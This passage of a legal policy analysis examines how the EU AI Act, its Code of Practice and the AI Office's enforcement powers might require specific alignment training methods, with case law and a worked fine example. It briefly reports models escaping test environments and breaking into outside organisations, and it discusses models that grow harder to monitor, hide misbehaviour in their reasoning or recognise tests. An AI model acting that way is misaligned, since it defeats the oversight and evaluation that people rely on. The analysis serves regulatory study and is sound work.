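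Providers need not wait for European bodies to issue standards. In recital (d) of the Code, Samwald and colleagues allow for the possibility that signatories rely on international standards as far as these cover the chapter's provisions. Using such a standard would help a signatory show that it follows the Code, but would not give it the presumption of conformity.

### Voluntary standards with legal effects

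Two judgments show that a standard can be voluntary and still have considerable legal force.

In *Fra.bo* (C-171/11), an Italian company made copper fittings for water pipes and sold them in Germany with a certificate from the DVGW, a private German association. The DVGW then introduced a test in which a fitting's seal had to withstand hot water for 3,000 hours, and refused to extend the company's certificate without it. German law did not require the certificate, but it presumed that certified products met the legal requirements, and hardly anyone bought fittings without one. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods applied to the DVGW's standard-setting and certification, because the association in practice controlled access to the German market.

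A private standard for AI models could gain similar power if customers and officials treated it as the only convincing proof of safety. Companies could then argue that the body that wrote it must respect EU law when excluding competing methods. The comparison is distant for now, because no private body certifies systemic-risk models for the AI Act and a provider without a certificate can still give the Commission its own evidence.

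In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a builder sued the supplier of the stone laid beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The building's floors and ceilings had cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such material. In 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. Use of the standard remained voluntary, and it did not bind the Irish court on how to establish whether the stone matched the contract.

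If a harmonised standard named data filtering, the Court of Justice could therefore decide what counted as adequate filtering. That would give the method a firmer legal meaning than guidance could. The method would also have to be public. In 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified access to several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, citing their status as EU law. A company that wanted to keep its best training method secret would have good reason not to offer it to a standards committee.

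### How likely each route is to name a method

These estimates cover the period to the end of 2028 and depend heavily on whether a serious incident makes governments more willing to intervene.

| Route | Effect on a provider that leaves the method out | Likelihood of naming an alignment method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance on mitigation | Signatories must read the Code accordingly; others should expect questions | Fairly likely as one option among several, unlikely as the only one |
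| Interpretive report on safety mitigations | Persuasive only | Likely to give examples, if the Commission publishes one |
| Revised Code | Signatories must justify a substitute, if the drafters use the model of the security rules | Possible, mainly for open models |
| Common rules or common specifications | Breach of a binding rule, or a duty to justify an equivalent | Very unlikely |
| Harmonised standard | No presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | Very unlikely by 2028; later, a test protocol is more likely than a training method |

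Guidance is the most likely route because the AI Office can issue it without the companies' consent and correct it within months. Speed matters because even a well-supported recommendation in this field can be out of date a year later. But this flexibility also makes guidance easier to resist, since companies can point out that the office may soon revise it.

In the test case, official guidance would most probably advise providers of highly capable open models to filter their training data or show that other safeguards survive comparable retraining. For signatories, that would satisfy a modest form of the fourth premise, because each would have to answer the same question and bear the burden of proving an alternative. Meta could reject the guidance as an interpretation of a Code it never signed, but it would still have to show the Commission that its own means were adequate. If filtering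 were the only method with good evidence behind it, not having signed would be of limited help to Meta.

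## Enforcement by the AI Office

If a provider is prepared to ignore guidance, the AI Office has to use its formal powers, which apply to one company at a time. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Office as the only authority that can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), national market surveillance authorities can only ask the Commission to act. This supports the fourth premise a little, because providers don't face several national regulators with different views of the same method, as companies sometimes do in data protection.

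### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The additional information matters more for alignment, because a provider's documentation has to describe alignment training only if there was some, but the Commission can ask why there was none, which other methods the company tested and what it found.

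The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its tasks.

A request for information cannot make a provider change its model, but it does create a written record. If a company tells the AI Office in March that it rejected a competitor's training method as too expensive, it cannot claim in October that it had never heard of the method.

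### Evaluations

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. Such an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the Panel, according to EUR-Lex.

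*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how much access the testers can get. The rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging during the tests, which presumably stops the company from learning the test questions.

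This is enough access to test several alignment methods properly. With the weights, testers can switch off the filters and see whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, or retrain a copy to measure how quickly its safeguards disappear. Only training records would show whether the company penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and the Commission can request those under Article 91.

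The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider, or with another provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This rule may make it harder to appoint the most experienced testers, since two of them, METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with OpenAI.

### Requests for mitigation measures

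The powers in the European Commission's *Article 93* go further, because they reach the model itself. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

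The power to request compliance measures does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model and find a serious risk before it can tell the provider to comply with that duty by changing its training.

If it does, however, the power to request mitigation measures avoids most of the legal difficulty with Article 55. The provision granting this power doesn't contain the phrase "state of the art". The Commission must have a substantiated concern about a risk, but it doesn't have to show that the provider has broken any rule, so a provider could receive a request even if it had followed the Act on every reading. This power is the most direct way in the Act to demand a particular alignment method, and it can be used against Meta as well as Google.

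Article 93 does not specify whether the Commission or the provider chooses the mitigation measure. The power would be weak if a provider could answer any request with a token improvement, so the Commission must be able to specify at least how much the risk must fall. Requiring a particular training method is harder to justify, because a provider with a good filter will argue that retraining the model is far more burdensome and therefore not "necessary". The Commission could insist on the method only if the available substitutes did not reduce the risk enough, so it still relies on the third premise, though not on the first.

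As with guidance, a cautious official would therefore request a result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and leave the method open.

The only condition on the power to restrict or withdraw a model is that its use must be necessary and appropriate, and this power could influence training indirectly. If a company's most profitable model is off the market until the risk falls, the company will probably choose the method that will convince the AI Office fastest. That may well be the method its competitors already use, even if the company thinks another would work equally well.

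In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement (one based on a first look at the evidence). A company might challenge this power, because the Act required the Commission to set only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. Interim measures are also better suited to stopping a release than to changing how a company trains its models.

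### Commitments that become binding

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

For example, a company that planned to publish a model's weights might offer to keep them private and to filter dangerous biology out of the training data for its next model. The company would avoid a fine and a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission would get a specific alignment method without having to prove that the Act requires it.

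EU competition law has a similar procedure. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that the commitments may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, a commitment could make an alignment method compulsory for one company even if a court would not have upheld an order to use it. The commitment would therefore be poor evidence of what other companies must do.

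Competition law expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment, but Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list this as a ground for fines. The implementing regulation does let the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks its commitments. The Commission would then probably have to base a fine on the original infringement.

### Fines and the burden of proof

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for refusing a request for mitigation, even if it has never shown that the provider breached Article 55.

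The Act does not define negligence. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a 2023 data protection case, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. By analogy, a provider would struggle to claim ignorance of a danger its own tests had revealed, but could more plausibly argue that nobody had told it the Act required a better training method.

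The burden of proof is less clear, because the Act has no general rule on it for these cases. Under general principles of EU law, including the presumption of innocence, the Commission must prove an infringement before imposing a fine. But Article 55(2) requires a provider outside the Code to demonstrate that its own means of compliance are adequate.

The two rules are consistent if the provider has to produce evidence and the Commission has to prove the case as a whole. A provider that submits nothing, or only a general assurance that its model is safe, has failed to demonstrate adequate means, and the Commission can rely on that failure. If the provider submits credible tests, the Commission has to show why they are wrong or insufficient. In a dispute over alignment training, the provider must therefore explain and support its choice of method, but need not prove beyond doubt that the method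 is as good as every other. No court has yet confirmed this reading.

The Commission sets the size of a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether these reduce or increase the fine. A signatory that seriously tried to follow the Code can fairly ask for a reduction. One that signed the Code and then ignored it has little claim to one, and its signature shows that it knew what good practice was.

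Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. A provider could therefore face questions in 2031 about a model it trained in 2026.

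### The first four months

The enforcement powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a news report on Euronext.

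The first formal requests for information went to many more companies than these two. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, which fits the Commission's own statements. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission gave the same number on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), an AFP report that describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

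Borak reports that the questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The spokesman quoted by AFP said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright, so the questions on training may have concerned the use of copyrighted works rather than alignment. Alignment is more likely to have come up in the extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

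The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a false or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for declining to answer. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so a provider that did not answer would take a considerable risk.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

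The Commission followed up in November. According to Uuk, it asked about changes to the companies' safety practices, the number of incidents, and where those incidents had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a trend that the UK's AI Security Institute has measured.

The question about monitoring is the one most closely related to alignment methods. If a company replies that its model has become harder to monitor, the AI Office can ask whether the company used the model's written reasoning in training, and why. But the reported question is about a property of the models, and a company could answer it fully without defending any training method.

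*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

As of 6 December 2026, no public decision under the AI Act had depended on an alignment method. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines, requests for mitigation measures or formal model evaluations.

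### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The incidents may be a difficult first case. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc reports the opposing view, from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

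The Commission has two good replies. Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything inside a laboratory were exempt. The exemption also ends when a company places a model on the market. Stan reports that one of the models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and OpenAI could hardly claim a pre-market research exemption for a model that customers already pay for.

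Even if the companies win this argument, the Act will still affect alignment training. Training takes place before release, but it shapes how the released model behaves. The AI Office can test that model and ask how it came to behave as it does.

### Staff and expertise

Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and they may be largely the same group. The first round of requests covered more than 30 companies, so the Office has little more than one safety specialist for each.

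The think tank Pour Demain considers this too few and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, so its estimate may be high, but the office has trouble recruiting in any case. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire from every member state.

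The office can hire some outside help, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. According to the Commission, the office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the verification and control of AI systems.

Access to models was voluntary before August. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was slower with Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman responded that the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers began. The Commission can now require access, but it still needs someone to run the tests.

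These limits affect which demands the office can support with evidence. A small team with full access can measure how often a model gives dangerous help. To show that a different training method would have worked better on the same model, the office would ideally train the model both ways, but it almost certainly cannot afford to. It will have to rely on published research and results from other companies' models.

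### A worked case

Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual turnover sells access to a systemic-risk model and keeps the weights private. As in the earlier pathogen example, the company combines the older training method with a filter. In its own tests, the model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 2 of 1,000 attempts, down from 40 without either safeguard. Its competitors use the newer training method.

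A former employee tells the AI Office that the company tested the filter only against old jailbreaks. The Commission requests the test records and finds them insufficient, so the office evaluates the model. Its testers get useful help in 12 of 1,000 attempts with newer jailbreaks. The same attacks on two competitors' public products succeed only twice in 1,000 attempts.

The company's position depends partly on whether it signed the Code:

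| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Documents it needs | Technical documentation, safety framework, Model Report and reasons for its chosen measures | Technical documentation and evidence that its own means of compliance are adequate |
| Standard for its mitigations | Appropriate, which for a serious risk often means at least state of the art | Adequate, with the state of the art as evidence |
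| Limit on the remaining risk | The one in its own framework | None fixed in advance, unless it set one itself |
| What it has to explain | Why the older method and the filter together are as good as the newer method | Why they are good enough |
| Effect of the Code on a fine | The Commission must take its commitments into account | None |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €600 million |

**If the company signed the Code,** the AI Office would start with the company's own limit. Suppose its framework accepts no more than 5 harmful answers in 1,000. With a figure of 12, the company should not have released the model in this state. The Code also requires companies to test their mitigations with state-of-the-art techniques, and the outdated jailbreaks do not meet that requirement. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it does not automatically breach the Act. But the company can no longer rely on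 the Code to show compliance, and the same facts support finding a breach of Article 55, which explicitly requires state-of-the-art evaluation.

The AI Office would then have a good case without mentioning the training method. If the company improved its filter and the figure fell to 2 in a fresh test, the Office would have no reason to make it retrain the model, though the company might still have to pay a fine for the period when the risk was too high.

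**If the company did not sign the Code,** the case on evaluation is almost as strong, because Article 55(1)(a) applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. The case on mitigation is harder, because the company has no framework under the Code whose limit the AI Office could hold it to, and it can point out that it reduced the figure from 40 to 12. The AI Office would have to show that 12 is too high for such a serious danger, that the company could have done better at a reasonable cost, and that it knew or should have known this. The competitors' results are the AI Office's best evidence on all three points, but they don't show that the company had to use the same methods.

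Whether or not the company is a signatory, the Commission could avoid much of this argument by requesting a mitigation measure. The evaluation has arguably raised a serious and substantiated concern, so the Commission could ask the company to bring the figure below 3 within three months. If the company failed to comply, the Commission could fine it for that and would have to defend only its concern about the risk and its choice of measure.

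The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The actual fine would probably be much lower if nobody had suffered harm and the company had quickly improved its filter. Any more precise estimate would be a guess, because there are no earlier fines under Article 101.

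If the company published the weights, a better filter would no longer solve the problem. The Commission could much more plausibly request a change in training, or ask the company to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would have limited effect once people had downloaded copies.

### What a court could review

The company could challenge a fine before the General Court, which hears companies' cases against the Commission, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it.

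EU judges are restrained in reviewing technical judgements. In *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P), a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments, but said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it supports the conclusion. Judges would probably treat a complex assessment of an AI model similarly. They would not choose between two training methods themselves, but they could ask whether the testers attacked all the models equally hard and whether 1,000 attempts were enough. Judges would decide for themselves what Article 55 means.

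The company could probably also challenge a request for mitigation measures directly, since ignoring it can lead to a fine. But the request stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it, so a company that won after two years might already have retrained its model.

Secret evidence is a particular problem if the Commission relies on competitors' files. The implementing regulation gives a limited number of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts access to unredacted documents, with exceptions, while the company sees redacted versions. These advisers could test whether a competitor's method works better, but they are not allowed to pass on what they learn, so the company would not find out how to use it. The Commission could then use the competitor's results to show that a lower risk was possible, but not to fault the company for leaving out a secret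 method.

### Effects on the next provider

A fine or a requested measure binds only the company that receives it, but it can still change the legal position of other companies, mainly through the rule on negligence. Before the first decision, a provider can argue that nobody knew what adequate mitigation meant. Afterwards, a provider with a similar model and a similar result would find that hard to argue and would have to explain why its case was different.

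This works only if other providers can read the decision. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board about fines as appropriate but does not require it to publish its reasoning. The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision are confidential. This suggests that the Commission expects to release the rest.

How easily a decision can be applied to the next provider also depends on what the AI Office found. A finding that 12 dangerous answers in 1,000 are too many, when competitors' models give 2, carries over fairly easily because the AI Office can run the same test on the next model. A finding that the company should have used a particular training method is harder to reuse, since the next provider may have a larger model, a different filter or a newer method. The AI Office would have to consider each of these differences before reaching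 the same conclusion. The exception is an open model for which only data filtering has been shown to survive retraining. After a published decision against one provider of such a model, the next would face the same problem and have very few new arguments.

Commitments would carry over to other cases less than any other outcome. But a busy AI Office and a company eager to avoid a fine are most likely to prefer them, so the first alignment method to appear in a binding decision may be one that a company offered to use.

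## Arguments for and against requiring alignment methods this way

Hardly anyone has argued publicly for or against using a state-of-the-art clause to require alignment methods. Companies, civil society groups and scholars have mostly taken positions on the Code as a whole, the AI Act or technology regulation in general. Many of their arguments also apply to alignment training, but some of the more serious objections have no known advocate.

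### A minimum standard for competitors

Alignment training costs money and often protects people other than the customers who pay for the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on third parties, appear late or are hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

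Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its own rules in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to drop a promise, but it is also the standard economic case for a common rule.

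Drug companies also compete fiercely, but they rarely cut corners on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulation, liability and insurance, which raise the minimum safety standard for the whole industry. The comparison makes the AI Act look stronger than it is, because a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine and a model provider does not need approval to release a model.

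*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model in which a regulator announces minimum safety levels, the developer of a general-purpose AI model invests, and specialists who adapt that AI model then invest. A weak minimum for the specialists alone can reduce safety, but well-chosen minimums for both the developer and the specialists can leave everyone better off. This supports placing duties on the companies that train the AI models, as the AI Act does.

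How well a minimum standard works depends on enforcement. Suppose a provider with €20 billion in annual turnover can save €50 million by leaving out an alignment method, and the maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance of the full fine is below about 8 percent (50/600), the expected fine is less than €50 million, and the provider gains by leaving the method out.

An 8 percent chance of a fine is enough only if the regulator imposes the full fine, which is unlikely. With a fine of €60 million, the provider gains by not adopting the method unless the chance of a fine exceeds 83 percent. If the AI Office also made it adopt the method afterwards, at the same cost of €50 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 45 percent. These figures leave out reputational damage and lost sales if the office takes the model off the market, which may deter a company more than the fine.

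Vague wording also lowers the chance of a fine, because negligence is harder to prove when nobody has said which method a provider should have used. This weakens the minimum standard meant to protect careful companies.

Uneven enforcement could harm the companies that comply. An earlier essay quoted in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* warns that regulation may be too hard to enforce on everyone, so only responsible developers would follow it. In the EU, signatories to the Code have accepted stricter wording than Meta, which did not sign. If the AI Office pressed only signatories to adopt an expensive method, they would have a reason to leave the Code.

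Competition can encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies build products on a provider's AI and bear costs when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for safer AI, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally increases that investment. Audits and fines increase it further but reduce profits and might slow adoption. The market argument works best for faults that customers notice. A bank that uses a model to answer its customers' questions loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a toxin, so the case for a minimum standard is strongest for systemic risks.

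### A standard that can change without a new law

An open clause also lets the standard rise without new legislation, which is why The Future Society calls terms such as "state of the art" dynamic references. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it praised flexible standards and said that the industry was still developing best practices for assessing systemic risks. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to taking effect in July 2026. That is quick for an EU law, but AI companies can change their training methods faster.

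The standard can also fall, because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept as best. If the leading companies all abandoned an expensive method and gave plausible reasons, the minimum could drop without a vote or an announcement. The public register that The Future Society recommends would make such a drop easier to notice, because an official would have to remove the method from the list.

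Supporters of open wording also argue that regulators should not choose a technology in advance. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, distinguish three versions of this principle: the law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, survive technical change without constant amendment, and leave the choice between innovations to companies and their customers. Amazon and Microsoft helped support the project behind the paper, but the views are the authors' own.

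Meyers and colleagues cite the Act's state-of-the-art clause for high-risk systems as a good example of adaptive regulation. But they want laws to require results "instead of specifying how an AI System must be designed or trained". Their argument therefore supports the clause but counts against using it to make a training method compulsory. It would be odd to defend the clause's open wording for not favouring any technology, and then welcome it for making one technology hard to avoid.

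The AI Office also has to accept or reject providers' claims about their methods, such as a claim that one provider's filter works as well as a competitor's training method. Meyers and colleagues accept that regulators will settle such details, because regulators have more expertise than legislatures and can revise their decisions faster. Regulators need enough experts to do this. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The office has about 40 people working on AI safety.

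### What providers can know in advance

Meta refused to sign the Code partly because of legal uncertainty. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The heads of leading European companies had just asked for a two-year pause in applying the Code and the Act, partly because they found the Act too complex (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025).

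Critics with less commercial interest also see this problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* notes that the Act's ambiguity may leave regulators as unsure as developers about whether a company's safety practices are adequate. The Code was meant to resolve this ambiguity, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that it still gives companies too little operational guidance to build effective risk management.

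Uncertainty about what counts as state of the art is a bigger problem for alignment training. A company might choose its training data in January, finish training in June and release the model in September. If experts agree in July that a new way of filtering the data is much better, the company can still add an output filter, but it would have to retrain the model to use the new method. A fair rule would judge the training by what the company could have known when training began, and would use later knowledge only to decide whether the model needs extra protection before release.

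*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes a dilemma between rules that are obsolete before they take effect and rules that leave companies unsure how to comply. The chairs think regular updates would make the Code more predictable, and guidance as detailed as the European Commission's report on Commitment 8 could help between updates. But guidance that describes a training method more exactly will need to be rewritten sooner.

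Companies want different things from the rules. Meyers and colleagues consider the Act's 10^25 threshold understandable because industry had asked for something specific and measurable, but they doubt it will remain a good proxy for what a model can do. A named alignment method could likewise give companies certainty at first and good reason to complain three years later.

### How a weak method could become permanent

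Suppose ten providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests in the same way, and officials and auditors learn to look for that method. An eleventh provider develops a technique that works better on small models. To rely on it, the provider has to show that it is at least as good as the old method, but only the old method has been tested for years on large models. The provider's lawyers advise it to keep the old method, so the evidence for the new one is never gathered.

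Nobody seems to have made this argument about alignment methods in particular. Meyers and colleagues come closest, warning that parts of the Act could lock in particular technologies and business arrangements. In their example from telecoms, the EU's 2002 definition of an electronic communications service covered ordinary telephone calls but not internet services such as Skype. Services that often did the same job therefore came under different rules, and companies complained until a later law removed the distinction.

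The Code gives newer methods some protection, since it defines the state of the art as going beyond common practice and allows alternatives that work equally well. But the burden of proof still falls on the newer method. A company can test a new filter while keeping the old one running behind it. Training methods are harder to combine because they change the same weights, so a company may have to give up the familiar method to find out whether the new one is better. Officials could reduce this problem by accepting weaker evidence for a new method during a limited release to vetted users.

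### Training for the test and keeping quiet

A provider might also train its model to pass the regulator's test without making it much safer. For example, the AI Office might find that a model gives useful help with 12 of 1,000 requests about pathogens. The provider trains the model on similar requests, and the figure falls to 1. When other experts write a new set of requests, the figure is still 10.

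Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* similarly objects that the Act's threshold for systemic risk could lead developers to keep their models just below it instead of making them safer. No prominent critic appears to have applied this objection to alignment tests. It deserves more attention there, because new and secret questions would help against narrow training but not against models that recognise when they are being tested.

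Prescribing a method wouldn't solve this either, because a company can do the required training on poor examples, document it and end up with a model that is no safer.

If a company pioneers an expensive method and publishes good results, the AI Office may begin to expect the method, first of all from that company, which can hardly claim that the method is impractical. It would then be difficult for the company to drop the method to save money. A cautious company might therefore keep its results to itself or never run the experiment. Secrecy could also make it harder for companies to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

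No one seems to have made this objection either. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe, but that complaint is about having to share information, not about a company raising the standard for itself.

Some pioneers may benefit from a higher standard, because a company that has already paid to develop a practice has an advantage if its competitors must catch up. Anthropic, for example, pointed out that the safety frameworks in the Code "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The incentive to hide a method is therefore probably strongest when the method adds a large cost to every new model, since the pioneer would have to keep paying too. The AI Office could promise that for, say, two years it will not hold a voluntary experiment against the company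 that tried it. Competitors would then wait longer for a clear signal, but more companies might be willing to experiment.

### Private practice as public law

A method could become compulsory because most large companies use it, without any parliament having voted for it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) raised questions about the Act's democratic legitimacy before the Code existed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous participant linked the AI race to de facto standards created by giant providers.

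Critics can find some evidence in how the Code was drafted. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre, point out that no EU legislation governs how the Commission develops codes of practice. They cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that industry had privileged access to meetings. Experts in the working groups also said the process lacked transparency in its final months. Some civil society organisations think the final Code gives providers too much freedom to shape their own compliance, while other critics think it extends the Act too far. Torchio and Goodger consider the text an acceptable compromise but want official rules for drafting future codes.

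Soder and Prović think the process used to draft the Code could be a more legitimate way to write standards than traditional standards bodies, which usually allow little public input and charge fees that can exclude smaller organisations. More than 1,000 participants contributed to the Code, and independent experts mediated between them. Soder and Prović acknowledge that some of this participation may be only for show.

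A good drafting process doesn't help if a method becomes compulsory later through company practice and enforcement. A better defence is the principle from the Kalkar case that a legislature may delegate technical details but not fundamental decisions. How to train a model to follow a rule is mostly a technical question, so officials could reasonably expect companies to use an effective way of teaching a model its written principles. Which rules the model should follow is often a political question, and officials who used the same clause to decide which political or medical questions every model must refuse would be making a decision that belongs to a parliament.

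### The cost for smaller providers

A method that costs €50 million would use 0.25 percent of annual turnover at a company with €20 billion in turnover, but 10 percent at one with €500 million. Meyers and colleagues add that open rules can be harder for small firms to apply, because the firms have to engage with regulators and assess the effects of their own technical choices. Agence Europe reports in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* that the trade association CCIA Europe also called the Code's burden disproportionate, but CCIA Europe mainly represents large American companies.

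The fines can be too small to make a company use an expensive alignment method. A company with €500 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so it would save money by leaving out a method that costs €50 million, even if it were certain to pay the full fine once. Only the threat of having its model restricted or withdrawn could make the method worth paying for.

Few small companies have trained systemic-risk models so far, but that may change. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the compute threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and the chairs expect far more. The Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, such as exemptions from some reporting. Simpler compliance is easy to justify for paperwork but not for safeguards, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a start-up releases it. A public institute could help more by publishing a well-tested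 data filter that any company could use for free.

### Other ways to regulate

Instead of relying on state-of-the-art clauses, legislators could name alignment methods in the law, set targets for results, or require companies only to disclose what they do. These approaches differ most clearly in two of the harder cases: an open model with advanced knowledge of biology, and a model whose written reasoning may hide misbehaviour.

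| Approach | Open model | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Name the method in law | The provider must filter its training data, even after something better appears | The provider must not reward or penalise the reasoning, even if monitoring it no longer helps |
| Set a target | Safeguards must survive a fixed amount of retraining | Monitors must catch a fixed share of misbehaviour, but the model may recognise the test |
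| Require disclosure only | The provider publishes how it filtered the data and may release a dangerous model anyway | The provider publishes whether it trained on the reasoning, so outsiders can judge how far to trust it |
| Use a state-of-the-art clause | The provider filters the data or proves that something else works as well | The provider avoids such training or names an equally good safeguard |

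Naming a method in law would give companies the most certainty and put the choice to a vote. None of the companies, civil society groups or scholars discussed here has called for it, probably because the methods change too quickly.

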